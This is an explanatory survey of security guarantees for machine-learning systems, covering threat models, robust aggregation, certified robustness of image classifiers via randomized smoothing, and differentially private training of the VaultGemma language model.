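# Realistic security guarantees for machine-learning systems against powerful attackers

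## What a security guarantee says, and why none covers every attacker

Machine-learning systems, such as spam detectors, medical image readers and chatbots, are programs that get their behaviour from data. Engineers choose a type of model and a training procedure, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit a large set of examples. The trained model then produces outputs for new inputs. A criminal may want to get malware past a detector, someone else may want to recover a patient's record from a model trained on it, and a rival company or foreign government may want to steal the model itself. *SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of the field, sorts such attacks under the three traditional headings of computer security: confidentiality (the secrecy of the model and its training data), integrity (whether an attacker can choose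 the outputs) and availability (whether legitimate users can still get meaningful outputs).

A security guarantee states that a named property holds, within a stated bound, against a stated class of attackers and under stated assumptions. This is stronger and narrower than the evidence for most defences, which is that somebody tried the known attacks and they failed. Some guarantees can be proved outright, but nobody can prove one that covers every attacker, at least for a system that does anything useful.

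### The parts of a guarantee

Security researchers often write a guarantee as a game between a defender and an attacker. A very small learning system, for example, might combine temperature reports from nine weather stations in a town into one published figure. The defender first commits to a program for combining the reports. The attacker, who knows the program and can see every station's true reading, then takes over some of the stations and chooses what they report. The program publishes its figure, and the attacker wins if the figure lies outside the range of the honest stations' readings.

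If the program publishes the plain average, the attacker needs to control only one station to distort it. If eight honest stations report 20 degrees and the ninth reports 380, the average is 60, and a larger false report would move it further. Real systems that train one model across many machines have the same weakness. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a single malicious machine can skew a simple average of the machines' messages by any amount.

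Now suppose the program publishes the median, the fifth-lowest of the nine reports. An attacker with four stations can place at most four reports below the lowest honest reading, so the median cannot be below it. For the same reason, the median cannot be above the highest honest reading, so the attacker always loses. The full guarantee is as follows.

| Part | In the weather example |
|---|---|
| Property | The published figure lies within the range of the honest readings |
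| Attacker's goal | A figure outside that range |
| Attacker's knowledge | The program and all nine true readings |
| Attacker's access | The reports of at most four stations |
| Attacker's resources | Unlimited time and computing power |
| Bound | Zero degrees outside the range |
| Probability of failure | Zero |
| Assumptions | Honest stations report what they measure, and nobody alters their reports on the way |

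A threat model consists of the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and resources. A security guarantee has no definite meaning unless it specifies all four. For example, the claim "the median is secure" is true if the attacker controls four stations but false if the attacker controls five.

It is safer to assume that an attacker knows a lot about the system. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives several reasons not to rely on keeping the model secret. An insider can leak it, and someone who owns a device that runs it can extract it. An outsider who can only send queries can use the answers to train a copy, and attacks that work on the copy often work on the original too. The usual standard is therefore an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it.

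A failure probability of zero is rare. Suppose instead that the attacker gets into each station's computer with probability 10%, independently of the others. The chance of getting five or more is then about 0.0009, so the guarantee fails roughly once in 1,100 attempts. That number depends heavily on the assumption of independence. If all nine stations run the same software with the same flaw, the attacker gets all of them or none, and the failure probability rises to 10%, more than a hundred times higher. Papernot notes that letting several different models vote can improve security in machine learning, whereas mixing operating systems in an ordinary computer network mostly makes it more complicated and so harder to defend.

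### The same game for an AI system

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) defines a game of this kind that is meant to fit anything from an image classifier to an AI agent. Four yes-or-no settings determine whether the attacker can see the model, insert data into its training, insert text into the material it reads alongside a user's question, and query it to see its answers. A rule, written φ, classifies each result as acceptable or unacceptable, and the attacker wins by getting an unacceptable one.

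Models also fail without any help, and the definition allows for that. If p is the probability of an acceptable result when nobody interferes, the attacker's advantage is

Adv = Pr[attacker wins] − (1 − p).

If a system gives acceptable results 97% of the time, and an attacker can raise its failure rate from 3% to 10%, the attacker has an advantage of 7 percentage points. For a given setting of the switches, the system is secure with bound ε if no efficient attacker has an advantage above ε. An attacker is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

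The hard part is defining φ. For the weather stations it takes one line, but Villa and colleagues concede that nobody can define correctness or usefulness as an algorithm for a general-purpose assistant. Their game is still a good way to lay out who can do what, but a proof about "harmful answers" would need a mathematical definition of harm. It is much easier to prove properties such as "the label does not change", which anyone can check mechanically.

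### Why the system must also be useful

A system can win every security game by giving the same output whatever its input. If the weather program ignored its reports and published 20 degrees every day, no attacker could change the forecast. Yin and colleagues point out that in joint training, a scheme that always outputs zero is immune to malicious machines but statistically worthless. A chatbot that refuses every request is likewise secure but useless.

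A guarantee therefore needs to be paired with a requirement that the defended system still does its job. Villa and colleagues define this requirement, which they call completeness, as a second game without an attacker. It demands more than true answers, because an assistant could answer "what is my next meeting?" with "the one which follows your current meeting", which is true but unhelpful.

Once usefulness is part of the demand, security has a price that can be calculated. The median of nine readings is a noisier estimate than their average. If the stations' errors follow a bell curve, its typical error is about a fifth larger, and the town pays that on every quiet day when nobody attacks. Sometimes one can even prove that part of the price is unavoidable. For joint training on m machines with n data points each, of which a share α is malicious, Yin and colleagues show that for a standard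 class of problems no algorithm can get its error below the order of

(1/√n) × (α + 1/√m).

With 100 machines and no attackers, the bracket is 0.1. If a tenth of the machines are malicious, it is 0.2, so the floor doubles. Adding more machines shrinks the second term but does not change α.

### The argument from unlimited access

Suppose the attacker controls all nine stations on a day when the town is at 20 degrees, and sends exactly the reports that honest stations would send on a day when it is at 35. The program receives the same nine numbers on both days, so it can't tell them apart. If it correctly publishes 35 on the hot day with probability p, it also publishes 35 on the cool day with probability p. The more accurate the program is when the stations are honest, the more reliably the attack works, and only programs that ignore their data escape it.

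The argument doesn't depend on temperature or on how clever the program is. It also holds if the reports are a language model's training set and the two days are any two states of the world that call for different answers. The argument also shows how many lying stations a program can withstand when the attacker controls only some of them. If stations one to five report 35 and stations six to nine report 20, either the first five are lying about a cool day or the last four are lying about a hot one. A program that withstands four liars has to publish 35, so it fails against five. The median already withstands four, so no program can withstand more liars than the median does here.

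The same applies to an attacker who controls the inputs. If they replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a good classifier should answer "dog". An attacker who controls the hardware can skip the model and write the output directly. Papernot argues that a model can only be as secure as the system that hosts it. Similarly, no privacy method can keep records secret from someone who can open the original file.

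So every guarantee restricts access somewhere. It may limit the share of contributors the attacker controls, the amount by which an input can change, or what the attacker gets to see. Villa and colleagues, whose game lets the attacker rewrite all the training data, had to put the restriction into the rules for winning. Their example is an attacker who trains a model to hold that elephants can fly and then asks it whether elephants can fly. They class this as a trivial win and do not count it. That is reasonable as a definition, but it does nothing for the owner of the model, who still has to keep the attacker away from the training data by other means. (Theorems about filters, the programs that block harmful prompts or outputs, reach a limit by a different route, from how little computing power the filter has.)

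### Unlimited computing power is a different matter

Unlimited access is different from unlimited computing power. An attacker with four weather stations cannot defeat the median even with an infinitely fast computer, because there is nothing to compute. A guarantee that holds however much computing power the attacker has is called information-theoretic. The best-known example in machine learning is differential privacy, which limits how much one person's record can change what a computation outputs. Papernot describes such guarantees as holding regardless of the adversary's knowledge and capabilities, but "capabilities" should be read narrowly here, to include computing power and outside information but not a copy of the raw records.

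A computational guarantee holds only if solving certain problems takes more computation than the attacker can perform. Nearly all practical cryptography depends on this condition, and guarantees that look independent of cryptography often rely on it. The table above is valid only if nobody alters the honest reports on their way to the program. In practice, each station would attach a digital signature, a string that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly produce. An attacker who could calculate the secret keys could forge reports from all nine stations, and the proof about the median, though still correct, would offer no protection.

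Nobody has proved that calculating such keys is hard. Whether it is depends on P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows a way to find one that is significantly faster than trying all the groups. Secret keys are also easy to check, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. If P equalled NP, and the method for solving such problems were fast in practice, an attacker could find a key about as easily as check it, and public-key cryptography would no longer be secure.

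Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, 2026, and the post advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. Even a proof that they differ would not be enough for cryptographers, because it would show only that some cases of some problems are hard, while a cryptographic scheme needs randomly chosen cases of one particular problem to be hard. An algebraic version of the question was settled in November 2026. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof from Anthropic that computing the permanent, a formula much like the determinant of a matrix but without the minus signs, takes more additions and multiplications than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. This is a major theorem, but it does not make any encryption scheme safer.

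The assumptions behind a guarantee can also weaken. Pimpale (2026), in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It*, warned in September that AI-powered mathematics might break the "shaky math assumptions" behind public-key encryption. On December 2, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", while the National Security Agency urged operators of classified and military networks to move faster to newer, quantum-resistant methods. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that two days later the government had still not identified the affected systems.

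A computational guarantee can therefore expire, and nobody knows when. This matters more for secrecy than for signatures. A defender can replace a weak signature scheme before anyone exploits it, but an attacker who recorded encrypted traffic years ago can decrypt it once someone finds a way to break the encryption.

### How to measure accuracy, speed, privacy and security

Accuracy is the share of correct predictions on test examples that the model did not train on, and the error rate is the share of incorrect ones. Papernot and colleagues give the standard form of an accuracy guarantee, which is that with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model's expected error is within ε of the best available model's. Like a security guarantee, this has a bound and a failure probability, but it covers chance rather than an attacker. It assumes that test cases come from the same source as the training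 data. It also concerns an average, so a model can score 100% and still be wrong on inputs that practically never occur. Because attackers look for those inputs, a high test score is not evidence of security.

The separate measures of speed are the delay before an answer, the computation each answer takes, and the time or computation training takes. In joint training, communication also affects speed, and Yin and colleagues measure it by the number of rounds in which machines exchange messages.

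Privacy is measured by leakage, which can be defined using another game. In a version that Villa and colleagues take from earlier work, the attacker picks every record in a training set except the last and names two candidates for that one. A coin flip decides which candidate goes in. The attacker then studies the trained model and guesses which candidate was used. Blind guessing is right half the time, so the leakage is the amount by which the attacker's success rate exceeds one half.

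The attack success rate is a common measure of security, and its meaning depends on whether it comes from testing or from a proof. If testers break a system in 2% of attempts, the best possible attack succeeds at least about that often, and perhaps far more. A proof instead sets an upper limit on the success rate of any attacker in the stated class. If a report gives "2%" without saying which it means, readers can't tell whether the figure is a lower or an upper bound.

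The second measure is the cost of an attack, called the work factor. Engineers compare it with what the attacker can afford. Papernot's example is CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Making them harder for machines achieves little, because people will solve large numbers of them for very low pay.

Cost also limits most real security. In *Computer Security in the Real World*, a paper that dates from 2004, Lampson (2020) observes that no lock is meant to stop a determined burglar, because perfect defences cost too much. Banks can build very good safe deposit boxes, but people put almost nothing in them because they are expensive and a nuisance to visit. Practical security balances the cost of protection against the probability of a loss times the cost of recovering from it. Lampson thinks the same applies to computer systems, since secure software is complicated and therefore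 imperfect, and it gets in the way of other things people want. The argument about access rules out certain guarantees even for flawless software, while Lampson's explains why a real system may fail to meet the guarantees that remain.

Lampson's balance depends on attackers being caught and punished. Locks can be mediocre because burglars who get past them are caught often enough to make burglary not worth the risk. In national security, he notes, there are no police or courts to punish the attacker, so security depends much more on the defences themselves.

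## An image classifier with a certified radius

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. ImageNet, the standard large test, has 1,000 labels, so random guessing is right 0.1% of the time. The best ordinary classifiers are right about 91% of the time. Researchers can prove that the label will stay the same under some kinds of change to the picture.

### Adversarial examples

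An attacker can usually make a classifier mislabel a picture it had labeled correctly by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. Adversarial examples are easy to construct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that attackers typically reuse the kind of calculation that trains a model, but adjust the picture instead of the model's parameters.

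The obvious defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate pictures designed to fool the classifier and train it on them with the correct labels. This helps but comes without a proof, and stronger attacks later defeated many defences that had looked good in tests. A certified radius is the size of input change within which a classifier's answer provably stays the same, whatever the attack.

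The size of a change to a picture is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in its colour values, with each value measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of size 1 could move a single value across its whole range of 255 levels, or 1,000 values by 8 levels each. A typical ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, about 150,000 values, so a change of size 1 spread evenly over the picture moves each value by less than one level.

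### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any classifier into one with a certified radius. Lecuyer and colleagues used it to train the first certified ImageNet classifier, but their proof gave a smaller radius than the method actually guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out the exact radius in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

The program makes many copies of the picture and adds random noise to every colour value in every copy. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. An ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels each noisy copy, and the program returns the label that comes up most often.

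Let pA be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, A, and let pB be the probability of the runner-up. The program's answer then stays the same for every change smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. The noise in each copy has a total size of about 194, which is about 300 times the size of the change it protects against.

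The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original picture and one around the altered picture. If the alteration is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap heavily, so the base classifier gets much the same copies and can't change many of its votes. To find out how many, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier, meaning the one that labels 90% of the first cloud A but as little as possible of the second. It turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of size d, it still gives label A to a share

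Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ)

of the copies, where Φ converts positions back into probabilities. In the example, a change of 0.3 reduces A's share from 90% to about 75%, and a change of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, where A loses its majority. Every other base classifier does at least as well. Since the worst one could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from pA and pB alone.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it applies even to large neural networks, whose decision boundaries nobody can analyse in detail. The guarantee is information-theoretic, so it holds even if the attacker knows every parameter and has unlimited computing power. But it requires fresh noise that the attacker cannot predict or choose.

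### The cost in speed

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it by classifying noisy copies of the image and counting the labels. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label, then 100,000 new copies to find a lower limit for pA. They allow a probability α = 0.001 that this limit is wrong, and they take pB to be 1 − pA.

Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower limit for pA is α^(1/n), which is less than 1, and this caps the radius.

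| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower limit for pA | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |

A hundredfold increase in computation therefore buys a radius only about 55% larger. Reaching 4σ would take about 220,000 copies.

In 2019, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500 pictures. Certifying all 50,000 pictures in the usual test set, at 100,000 copies per picture, takes over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, according to *RRISE* (2026).

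Answering without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' program took 0.15 seconds per picture and was right 65% of the time, though it declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it declined only 1%. The certificate protects the integrity of the label but not the availability of the service, because an attacker can use a change slightly smaller than R to bring the vote close to 50–50, so that the program often gives no answer.

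*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) calls smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because up to 0.1% of certificates may be false and each one takes thousands of runs. The second objection is harder to answer than the first, which seems weak to the extent that the failure rate is easy to lower. When all the copies agree, cutting the allowed failure rate α from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many copies for the same radius.

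Their own method needs no noise. They build a network whose output can never change by more than its input does, so a single run shows how far the input would have to move before the top label could change. The certificate is fast to compute and has no probability of failure, but the restriction makes the network much less accurate. With two billion parameters, it labels 41.0% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly and certifies 22.4% at radius 1, less than half the share that smoothing now certifies.

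### The cost in accuracy

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test pictures that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. A classifier must be useful as well as robust to score well on this measure, since one that labelled every picture "cat" would have an infinite radius but a certified accuracy of about 0.1%.

| ImageNet classifier | Unaltered pictures | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
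|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, best σ for each radius | 57–67% | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 0% |
| Diffusion denoising, σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 24.0% |

The diffusion figures come from *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), which tested a method that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. Diffusion models, which many image generators use, are trained to remove noise from images. The method uses one to clean up each noisy copy before the classifier labels it. The proof still holds because the theorem allows any base classifier, and the denoiser and classifier together count as one. The method raised certified accuracy by about 15 percentage points over the 2019 results at radii of both 0.5 and 1.0.

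The two diffusion rows show that increasing σ, which adds more noise, makes larger radii possible but hides more of the picture. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 1.6, so the result at radius 2.0 is zero. Doubling σ raises this limit above 2.0 but lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by 18 points. Sun and colleagues tried to avoid this tradeoff by having a second model choose σ for each picture. This gave good results across a wide range of radii on CIFAR-10, a test with small pictures and only ten labels. On ImageNet, their best version certified 60.6% at radius 0.5 and 48.0% at radius 1.0, which is worse than fixing σ at 0.5.

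Several other methods perform about as well as diffusion denoising or claim to do better. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) trains one network to both denoise and label, and certifies 64.0% at radius 0.5 and 51.2% at radius 1.0. With 500 test pictures the sampling error is about two points, so this effectively ties with the σ = 0.5 row. A smaller version takes six seconds per picture and certifies 62.6% at radius 0.5. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) reports a new best on ImageNet from training the classifier on the denoiser's worst mistakes. Diffusion methods were still ahead in May 2026, when *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* presented an alternative that runs 9 to 12 times faster but certifies fewer ImageNet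 pictures.

Defences without a proof are instead ranked by their accuracy under actual attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lets the attacker change every colour value in an ImageNet picture by up to 4 levels out of 255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's most robust ImageNet model labels 78.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.1% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. That model and the newest entries on the leaderboard date from 2024.

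The 62.1% and the certified 52.4% are not directly comparable. The leaderboard's attacker can make a change of total size 6.1, far beyond the certified radii above, but 62.1% is only what survived four attacks, and a better attack would lower it. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of attack matters. One leaderboard model scored 69.6% on unaltered pictures, 48.4% against a single common attack and 42.4% against AutoAttack.

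### Do robustness and accuracy conflict?

Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that the loss of accuracy is inherent and not just a result of poor training methods. Their argument is roughly as follows. Suppose a classifier has to tell cats from dogs using one strong clue and 10,000 faint ones. The strong clue is either +1 or −1 and points to the right animal 95% of the time. Each faint clue is a random number with mean 0.03 for cats and −0.03 for dogs, and standard deviation 1. One faint clue is almost useless, but the sum of all 10,000 gives the right answer 99.9% of the time.

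Now suppose an attacker can change every clue by up to 0.06. That is enough to make a cat's faint clues look exactly like a dog's, so the classifier that adds them up is right only 0.1% of the time. A classifier that uses just the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without the attacker. In this example, any classifier that is right 99% of the time on unaltered inputs is right at most 19% of the time under attack, however it was trained.

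Zhang and colleagues, who introduced the TRADES training method in 2019, divide error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error. Boundary error is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right but that lie so close to the boundary between two labels that an allowed change can push them across. For the leading ImageNet model on RobustBench, ordinary error is 21.2% and boundary error is at least 16.7%. TRADES gives boundary error an adjustable weight during training, so engineers can choose how much ordinary accuracy to risk for wider margins.

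Bunzel measured the loss of accuracy for 186 robust models. The 30 ImageNet models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary models with the same architecture. Only one of them beat its ordinary counterpart, by 0.4 points. The robust ImageNet models were 18 points behind the best ordinary model, but that comparison mixes the effects of robust training and better architectures.

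The usual reply is that today's models are far from the limit, and that more data and larger models can improve ordinary and certified accuracy together. Good evidence supports this. Robust ImageNet models published in 2019 averaged 62.6% on unaltered pictures, 25 points behind the best ordinary model of the time. By 2024 the average was 77.4% and the gap was under 14 points. On a 400-label version of ImageNet, Hu and colleagues raised ordinary accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% by making their network four times wider.

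Making a network larger does not always improve its certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a larger version of the same network gained 3.5 points of accuracy on unaltered pictures but lost 2.6 points of certified accuracy at the largest radius tested, about 0.42. Hu and colleagues attribute the loss to the small training set. When they added pictures generated by a diffusion model, the larger network improved on both measures, and doubling its size again helped further.

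Both sides can be right. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the conflict exists for some tasks, however much data there is, but they did not show that recognising photographs is such a task, or how large the unavoidable loss would be if it is. The results from larger models show that much of the past loss was avoidable, though nobody knows how much of the remaining gap can be closed.

### Attackers who make large changes

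All of this concerns an attacker who makes small changes to pixels, and critics from systems security doubt that many such attackers exist. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues studied the security of machine-learning products with millions of users. They concluded that most relevant attackers can't make tiny changes to the pixels a model receives, and that the rest have no reason to limit themselves to tiny changes. For example, someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter needs the picture to stay recognisable, but doesn't need to hide that it has been altered.

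The attacks they list are mostly physical. Researchers have designed glasses frames that mislead face recognition and stickers that make models misread road signs. Others projected images of pedestrians, stop signs and lane markings onto and around a road, which made a self-driving car stop or leave its lane. These changes are far outside any radius in the table above. A sticker that covers 1% of an ImageNet picture and changes the values there by half their range has size 19. Evtimov and colleagues also found that weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined several models' outputs, which a certificate for one model doesn't cover.

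Cullen and colleagues object to the certificate even within its own threat model. It guarantees that nearby pictures get the same label, but not that the label is right or that the picture is free of tampering, so an adversarial example can have a certified radius too. They warn that users who hear "certified" may drop other precautions. They also say that only trusted people should see certificates, because an attacker can use them to skip changes too small to alter the label.

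A certificate doesn't show that a label is correct, but it does rule out some attacks. If a received picture has a certified radius of 0.64, then no alteration smaller than 0.64 can have changed its label. This is useful to someone who has good reason to think that attackers are limited to such alterations, but few people do.

Defenders of the small-change model can reply that it is a minimum standard, because a classifier that fails against tiny changes will also fail against an attacker who can make larger ones as well. A proof at least ends the cycle of new attacks and new patches for the changes it covers. Smoothing can also be extended beyond pixel noise. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions that certify against rotations and shifts of the picture, other changes that preserve its meaning, and corrupted training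 data.

That reply works for changes that somebody can describe mathematically in advance, such as a rotation of up to ten degrees. It doesn't work for the projected pedestrian, because the camera records something that looks like a pedestrian, and a classifier that ignored it might ignore real ones too. The rest of the car has to deal with that attack, for example by checking the camera against other sensors.

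## A language model trained with differential privacy

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. In the process it memorizes some passages word for word, and an attacker can sometimes recover them by entering their opening words. If the collection includes emails or medical notes, those passages may contain private information. Training with differential privacy provably limits how much the model can reveal about any one record.

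### The definition

Take two training sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a certain record. Training involves random numbers, so either set could produce many different models. The training program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets D and D′, in either order, and every set O of possible models,

Pr[D produces a model in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[D′ produces a model in O] + δ.

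If ε and δ are both zero, the record makes no difference. That would hold for every record, so the model could learn nothing from its data. A useful model therefore needs an ε above zero.

VaultGemma, a language model that Google released in September 2025, has an ε of 2. Leaving δ aside, this means that studying the model can multiply an observer's odds that a certain email was in the training data by at most e², or about 7.4. An observer who starts out 50% sure that the email was included can become at most 88% sure, and one who starts at 1% can get to about 7%. Someone who answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 88% of the time and lies the other 12% gets the same protection. This guarantee is fairly weak, but it describes the worst case, and known attacks usually reveal much less than it allows.

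δ is an allowance for rare failures, and VaultGemma's is about one in nine billion. That sounds negligible, but the training set has about 13 billion records. A program that published each record in full with probability δ would satisfy the definition, and it would publish one or two of them on average. VaultGemma's training method doesn't work like that, but the value of δ alone wouldn't rule it out.

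### Any attacker, but an honest trainer

The guarantee is information-theoretic because the inequality in the definition holds for every set of models O. Whatever an attacker calculates, the models that lead them to a particular conclusion, such as "this email was in the training data", form one of these sets. A faster computer can help the attacker choose O, but it can't weaken the bound. The inequality also holds for every pair of training sets that differ in one record, so it applies even if the attacker already knows every other record. *The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) describes this as protection even from people "intimately familiar with the individuals they are targeting".

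In practice, the software doesn't quite meet the theorem's requirement for truly random noise. Computers usually calculate their noise from a short secret number. An attacker with unlimited computing power could in principle work out that number and subtract the noise.

The larger assumption is that the company training the model is honest. It has all the raw records, and nobody can confirm from the finished model alone that it added the noise it promised. Special hardware can hide data from the company's own staff, but that is a separate defence. NIST, the US standards agency, has issued guidelines for judging claims about differential privacy, because vendors may promise, for example, that nobody could ever re-identify a person in a database.

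In federated learning, users' devices keep their data and send updates to a shared model, but the finished model can still memorize the data. For this reason, *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) calls it an extremely damaging misconception that federated learning preserves privacy by itself.

The guarantee covers only the training data, not what users later type. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) describes a test on GPT-2, a small model, after private training with ε of 2, 4 and 8. At all three settings, someone who could see the model's internal activity while it processed a new prompt could pick out that prompt from 1,500 candidates every time.

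The guarantee holds even against an attacker who has a full copy of the model. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) calls this threat model a mismatch with most deployed models, whose users see only the outputs. It is the right threat model for VaultGemma, because Google published the parameters.

### How private training works

For each training example, the training program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per parameter, that shows how to adjust the model to predict that example better. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples, adjusts the model accordingly, and repeats with another batch.

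Private training adds two steps to ordinary training. First, the program clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to a fixed length, say 1, if it is longer. Then it sums the clipped gradients and adds random noise, drawn from a bell curve, to every number in the total. Clipping limits how much any example can contribute, and the noise hides a contribution of that size. A separate calculation, called privacy accounting, gives the ε for the whole training run.

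*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), Google's technical report on the model, gives a batch size of about 518,000 examples and noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit. One example can change the batch's total gradient by as much as the clipping limit, so its effect can be larger than the typical noise in that direction. An attacker who saw a single noisy total, and knew everything else about it, could guess whether the example was included and be right up to 79% of the time.

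But the program picks its batches at random. Over 100,000 steps, each of the roughly 13 billion examples was used only about four times, and the attacker doesn't know when. This uncertainty brings ε down to 2 for the whole run.

### VaultGemma's accuracy

VaultGemma has about one billion parameters. Its privacy guarantee applies to each training sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or about 750 words of English. Several short documents can share a sequence, and a long document is split across more than one. The technical report compares the model with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

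| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | GPT-2 | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | about 0% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 39.8% |
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 25% | 51.8% | 51.1% | 71.3% |
| HellaSwag (how a passage continues) | 25% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 61.0% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 50% | 68.0% | 70.5% | 77.4% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 50% | 62.0% | 61.8% | 68.8% |

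The blog post *VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) compares the model's usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. The gap is widest on general knowledge, probably because many facts appear in only a few documents and private training limits what a model can learn from so few.

Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that VaultGemma tends to state falsehoods where it lacks facts. They had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked each statement against Wikipedia. On science topics, Wikipedia supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's statements, 50.4% of Gemma 3's and 39.1% of GPT-2's, although the Wikipedia articles were written after GPT-2's release and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

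Part of these gaps may come from Gemma 3's newer design rather than from privacy. But Gemma 2 2B, which was trained on the same data mixture as VaultGemma and is about twice as large, also scored 50.3% on the science topics.

In a smaller experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts and varied how often each one appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that it saw once in each of 15 passes through the data. With ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and with ε of 13 or less it learned none of them even at that rate. These numbers don't carry over to VaultGemma, because the training set was tiny and the same privacy guarantee impairs learning much more on a small dataset. But the experiment does show that noise can prevent a model from learning a fact rather than only slow the learning.

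### The cost in computation and data

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at 18 noise levels. They used the results to predict how accurate a private model will be for a given amount of computation, data and privacy. Google used an updated version of these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma and predicted its final training error to within 1%.

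The main advice is to train a much smaller model on much larger batches. The privacy noise added to the sum of the examples' gradients stays the same regardless of batch size, so it is smaller relative to the sum when the batch is larger. When training uses 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one.

VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per parameter, while a common rule for ordinary training is 20. By that rule, the same computation could have trained an ordinary model with about 50 billion parameters. The table above therefore understates the loss from private training, because it compares models of similar size rather than models trained with equal computation.

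More computation also eventually stops helping. McKenna and colleagues estimate that, with data from 100 million people and ε = 1, this happens at around 10²⁰ operations and 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, the developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. For a private model with a billion parameters, they suggest data from a billion people, a "generous" ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

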